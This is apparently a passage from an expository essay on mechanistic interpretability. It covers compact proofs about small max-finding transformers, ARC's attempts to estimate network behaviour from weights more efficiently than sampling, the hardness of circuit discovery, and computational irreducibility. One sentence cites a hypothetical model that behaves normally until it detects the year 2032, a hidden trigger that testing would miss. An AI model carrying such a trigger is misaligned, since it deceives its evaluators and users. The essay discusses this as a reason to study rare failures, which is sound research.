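Hobbyists who rebuild video games avoid most of this trouble. Even when their source code compiles to exactly the original bytes, they can't know that the programmer wrote the same code, because a compiler may turn "x + x" and "2 × x" into the same instruction. But both versions produce the same game whatever the player does, so it hardly matters which one the programmer wrote. Researchers studying a large language model, however, can compare a reconstruction with the original only on the inputs they try, and two reconstructions that agree on all of those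 may still differ on others.

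## Whether an explanation can do better than running the network

Using an explanation in place of further tests of the network is a stricter check on it than comparing outputs. If the explanation captures the network's mechanism, researchers should be able to use it to answer some questions about the network with less computation than running the network on many inputs would take, or with a stronger guarantee. They can measure both the computation and the error in the answers, so this part of the dispute doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they understand the network.

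### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs are few enough for a computer to try them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% right.

Each network has a single attention layer and no MLP layers. The researchers found that it works in two steps:

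1. It gives each of the four numbers a weight that depends on the number's size. An increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4.
2. It copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights, so the largest number normally gets the highest score.

If the two largest numbers are 20 and 15, the 20 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as the 15, but if the input is 39, 39, 39 and 40, the 40 gets only about 53% of the total weight.

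Gross and colleagues then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. The brute-force proof ignores the explanation and runs the network on every input. The shorter proofs check fewer cases and assume the worst case for the rest. They resemble an ablation in which the unexplained parts of the network always take the values that reduce accuracy most.

One of these, the "cubic" proof, relies on attention taking a weighted average. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 12, 40, 20, the simplified versions include 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20. If the network gets all the simplified versions of an input right, it must get the original right too. The number of cases so grows with the cube of the number of possible values, not the fourth power. "Sub-cubic" proofs also use the finding that a number's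 weight depends on its size. This lets them group all the numbers well below the largest and check only the worst case.

The table shows the average results for the 151 networks. The number of arithmetic operations serves as a measure of a proof's length.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
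| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95%. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one but guarantees only 70%. The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a shorter proof relies on worst-case assumptions more often.

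The refinement in the table shows how understanding can make up for some of this loss. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another adds 1 − y, where y is 0 or 1. The total is always 1, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can only guarantee a total of 0. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on y can add them before looking for the worst case. Doing this for the real networks doubled the guaranteed accuracy with almost no extra computation.

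Gross and colleagues counted how many separate numbers each proof leaves unexplained. Brute force treats the network as a table of about a billion scores, while the cubic proof leaves about 16,000 numbers unexplained and the sub-cubic one about 8,000. They also found that proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, meaning those whose attention came closer to depending on size alone. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, using the tightness of the guarantee to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

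For someone who only wants to know how accurate a network is, sampling works far better than a proof. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be within 0.03 percentage points of the true figure. The advantage of a proof is certainty, because its result doesn't depend on a random sample.

That certainty is harder to get in larger networks because small errors build up. If ten steps can each be off by 1 in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the total is typically off by about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. With 1,000 steps, the figures are about 32 and 1,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem within a single attention layer. They approximated each of several matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made their limit on the error orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is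 often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel in practice. They also say that their proofs gave no new kind of insight into the networks.

Proofs can also cover a small region of inputs instead of all of them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for circuits in image-recognition networks. They join a circuit to the full network so that both receive the same image. A verification program then checks whether any image within a set distance of the original could make their outputs differ by more than a chosen amount. Their method finds circuits that pass this check, whereas circuits chosen by testing sample images often failed it, even for tiny changes to the image. Passing the check is a much stronger guarantee than agreement on a test set, but it doesn't cover images very different from the originals.

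### Estimates from weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might give up worst-case proofs and settle for reasoning about what typically happens. ARC, which funded their project, has made this its main line of research. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets random sampling as the standard to beat.

Suppose the aim is to find a network's average output over all its inputs. Running N random inputs and averaging the results gives

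expected squared error = V / N,

where V is the variance of the output from one input to another. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own length, that makes it possible to do at least as well without sampling. With this explanation, a method should be able to reach an average squared error of V/N or less in about the time that N runs would take. ARC expects such a method to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, as trained networks have.

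The method has to be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't managed to define this term formally, but it roughly means that the method must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. For example, suppose a network takes n binary digits as input, and a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2ⁿ, counting the 100 known outputs and keeping the estimate of 0 for the rest. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the method would need that explanation to give the right answer.

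This makes sense for someone worried about rare failures, though it looks like a perverse way to estimate an average. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing the model with earlier dates would never reveal the problem.

ARC illustrates the possible gain with the example of a disaster that occurs only if three conditions hold at once. If each condition has a probability of one in a million and they are independent, the disaster has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see it, but someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs. This estimate would be wrong if the conditions were not independent. If they always occurred together, for example, the disaster would be a trillion times more likely.

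The explanation doesn't have to be human-readable, but it must not simply state the average. To prevent this, ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so there isn't room to write down all the answers.

### A network with ten weights

One of the networks in AlgZoo is small enough to work through. It reads two numbers, x and then y, and gives the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. It has two units and works like this, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero:

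1. After reading x, the units hold p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x). Whatever x is, p − q = x.
2. After reading y, they hold u = ReLU(y − p + q) and v = ReLU(p − q − y). These are ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y).
3. The score for the first position is u − v = y − x, and the score for the second is v − u = x − y.

If x is 3 and y is 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position. The algebra proves that the network is right for every pair of different numbers, without anyone having to run it.

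The trained version is slightly wrong. The difference between its two scores has the form ax − by, where a and b take different values in six regions of the input plane. In four regions, a and b differ noticeably, but the answer is always right. In the other two, which contain the line x = y, a and b should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048. The boundary between the network's two answers is therefore tilted from that line by about 1/4,096 of a radian in both regions.

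The network is wrong only in the two slivers between the boundary and the line, which cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle of 2π. The input distribution is the same in every direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take about 13,000 runs to produce one error on average, and more than a million to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

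ARC also has a stricter test, based on how much information the explanation takes from the network without deriving it. Checking the signs of the ten weights, and whether four of them exceed 1 in size, uses 14 bits. Comparing a and b in the first four regions uses 4 more, and confirming that they nearly match in the other two uses about 22, for a total of about 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no greater than the information training used to select the weights. ARC thinks the ten-weight network plausibly passes.

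This analysis works through the regions almost one by one, and their number grows exponentially as the list gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, which reads three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It has no comparable estimate for the 432-parameter network, even though it knows what several of the units do. Its account of those units relies on approximations, and ARC has no way to track the errors they introduce.

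Sampling is easy by comparison. Running the 432-parameter network on a thousand random lists would show that it is right about 95% of the time, and the typical error in that estimate would be less than one percentage point. ARC says using this network's weights to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does would be a major research breakthrough, and it published the problem as an open challenge in January 2026.

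### Wide networks with random weights

The best results for estimating from weights are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a given MLP with random weights over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

If a unit computes ReLU(x) and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, calculus gives the unit's exact average output, 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An average of 100 samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Each unit in the next layer adds up the outputs of many such units, so its total is again close to normally distributed. One can calculate the mean and variance of this total from the weights. Repeating these steps layer by layer gives an estimate of the output.

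The totals aren't exactly normal, and units that share inputs are correlated, so the method also tracks cumulants. These are the means, the covariances and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution is from normal. If the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the best version takes time proportional to n/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε², whereas sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

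With 256 units per layer, the result depended on depth:

- With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000.
- With four hidden layers, they beat it by a factor of about 10 to 100.
- With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because the researchers haven't optimised the software.

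The method is particularly good at estimating rare events. If an event has probability p, estimating it from N samples gives a squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero gives p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever p is below 1/N. Wu and colleagues used their method to estimate how often an output exceeds a high threshold, with about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. Its estimates were typically off by less than 30%, even for probabilities 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

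This is a clear case of learning about a network's behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it. But a random network has no learned algorithm to recover. The method succeeds because the weights have no particular pattern, which lets the errors average out, whereas a trained network is interesting because its weights do have a pattern.

### The gap between random and trained networks

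After training, a few specific high-order correlations can matter more than all the low-order ones, so a method that tracks only low-order correlations may miss them. Wu and colleagues may have seen an early sign of this when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

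ARC hopes to solve the problem by recording which correlations matter and updating the record after each training step. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, gives a reason for watching the training instead of studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no one could learn anything from its code in a reasonable time except what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading its structure would be hopeless. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, so the argument mainly concerns what a method can guarantee for every possible network.

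The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which it has to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has solved several other problems whose instances are random. For example, *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers counting the solutions of random logic puzzles.

Some evidence comes from trained language models, although it concerns less ambitious methods. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares ways to estimate how often a small transformer will choose a particular unlikely token. Methods that use the network's internals did better than plain sampling. One of them, importance sampling, still runs the network, but on inputs chosen to make the rare token more likely, and then corrects for that choice. Knowledge of a network's internals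 can therefore make tests more efficient even while tests are still necessary.

### The difficulty of finding a small circuit

An explanation has to be found before it can save any work. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this is for networks made of MLP layers. In one version of the problem, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that by itself produces the network's output on a single given input.

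Trying every possible circuit is impractical, since even 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit, along with many related problems, is NP-hard. If a method always solved one of these problems in time that grew only as a fixed power of the network's size, it could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP). Limiting the number of layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many of the problems, even finding a circuit close to the smallest is hard.

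A small example from Hadad and colleagues shows why removing parts one at a time may not lead to the smallest circuit. A network has two binary inputs, A and B, and six parts. It combines the parts with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | B | A | A | A XOR B | A XOR B | 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output is always B. Part 1 is enough by itself, but someone who has narrowed the circuit down to parts 1, 2 and 3 might conclude that all three are necessary, because removing any one of them breaks it. They have to remove parts 2 and 3 together to discover that neither is needed.

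Less demanding questions can be easy to answer. Adolfi and colleagues describe "quasi-minimal" circuits, which work but contain at least one unit whose removal would break them. To find one, a researcher puts the units in any order and imagines deleting them one by one. Because the full network works and the empty one doesn't, at least one of these deletions must break a working circuit. A binary search, which halves the remaining range with each test, finds such a deletion in about 20 tests for a network of a million units. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, but it may still contain many useless units.

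The hardness proofs show that, unless P = NP, no method is efficient in the worst case, because a network can encode a difficult puzzle. They don't show that the networks people train are among the difficult ones. Engineers routinely solve very large instances of NP-hard problems in chip design and scheduling, because those instances have structure that makes them easier. Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers don't yet know what structure trained networks have, and that existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't work. The warning is fair, but methods could also disagree because a network contains several valid circuits.

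The proofs also concern circuits of limited size. The full network is always a working circuit, and an explanation can be useful without being the smallest possible. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition uses 433 units, but it is simple because the units' formulas share a pattern.

### Counting lesion experiments

Jonas and Kording disabled the 6502's transistors one at a time, which took 3,510 lesions. Testing every pair would have taken about 6 million, every group of three about 7 billion, and every possible group about 10¹⁰⁵⁶. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, asked whether choosing experiments cleverly could avoid the need for so many.

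Ramaswamy imagines a researcher who has an animal's complete wiring diagram and can record from, stimulate or silence any set of its neurons. The researcher faces six problems about a single behaviour, including finding the smallest set of neurons that can produce it when all the others are silent, and finding every neuron that belongs to all sufficient sets. Ramaswamy concludes that, unless P = NP, no general method can always solve any of the six without a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

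The network with six parts shows why it is hard even to say which neurons are indispensable. Removing part 2 alone breaks the network, so a lesion study would list part 2 as necessary. But removing parts 2 and 3 together does no harm. Similarly, some of the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped all three games might have proved dispensable if Jonas and Kording had also disabled others.

Ramaswamy's conclusion is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP supports. That assumption would rule out methods whose running time grows as a fixed power of the number of neurons, but not those whose running time grows faster than that and slower than exponentially. Ruling those out requires a stronger assumption, which many computer scientists also accept. The practical difference is small, because either kind of growth would be unmanageable for a large brain in the worst case.

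As Ramaswamy acknowledges, this too is a worst-case result, although the circuits that cause the difficulty look fairly simple. The paper adds a practical limit that doesn't depend on the worst case, which is that most animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has roughly 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so one experiment per second over a lifetime wouldn't be enough to test each neuron once. This limit matters much less for an artificial network, since researchers can copy it and run many ablations in parallel.

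Adolfi and colleagues point out that this work and a related study modelled biological networks as abstract graphs, so the results don't carry over directly to artificial ones. In the related study, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij proved that the task remains hard to solve, even approximately, after many of the usual practical obstacles are removed. All three results limit what lesions and circuit searches can be guaranteed to find, but none shows that an explanation would be useless to someone who already had it.

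### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram has made a different kind of claim, that for some processes there is nothing better than running them. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls these processes computationally irreducible. The usual examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change together according to a fixed rule. Two of these rules look very similar:

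- Rule 90: new value = left neighbour XOR right neighbour
- Rule 30: new value = left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR right neighbour)

If the row starts with a single 1, anyone can work out a cell's value after a million steps of rule 90 directly from the binary digits of its position and the step number. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random, and Wolfram argues that the only way to find a distant value is to calculate essentially all the steps before it. His claim about rule 30 is a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

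If some trained networks are irreducible in this sense, no method could predict their answer to a particular input faster than a complete emulation. Some explanations could still be useful, because a process with unpredictable details can have a simple average.

Rule 30 itself is an example. If each cell starts as 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others, then after any number of steps each cell is 1 with probability exactly one half. A cell's value after t steps depends on the starting cells up to t places away on either side. The leftmost of these affects the result only through XOR, so changing it always changes the result. Since that starting cell is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is the result. This argument is equally short for any number of steps, while sampling would give only an approximate answer.

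Wu and colleagues are interested in questions of this second kind. They conjecture that a mechanistic method with access to the training history could match any other way of estimating a network's average behaviour. If they are right, we should be able to estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without playing any games. Their list of problems for testing the conjecture includes the average behaviour of cellular automata.
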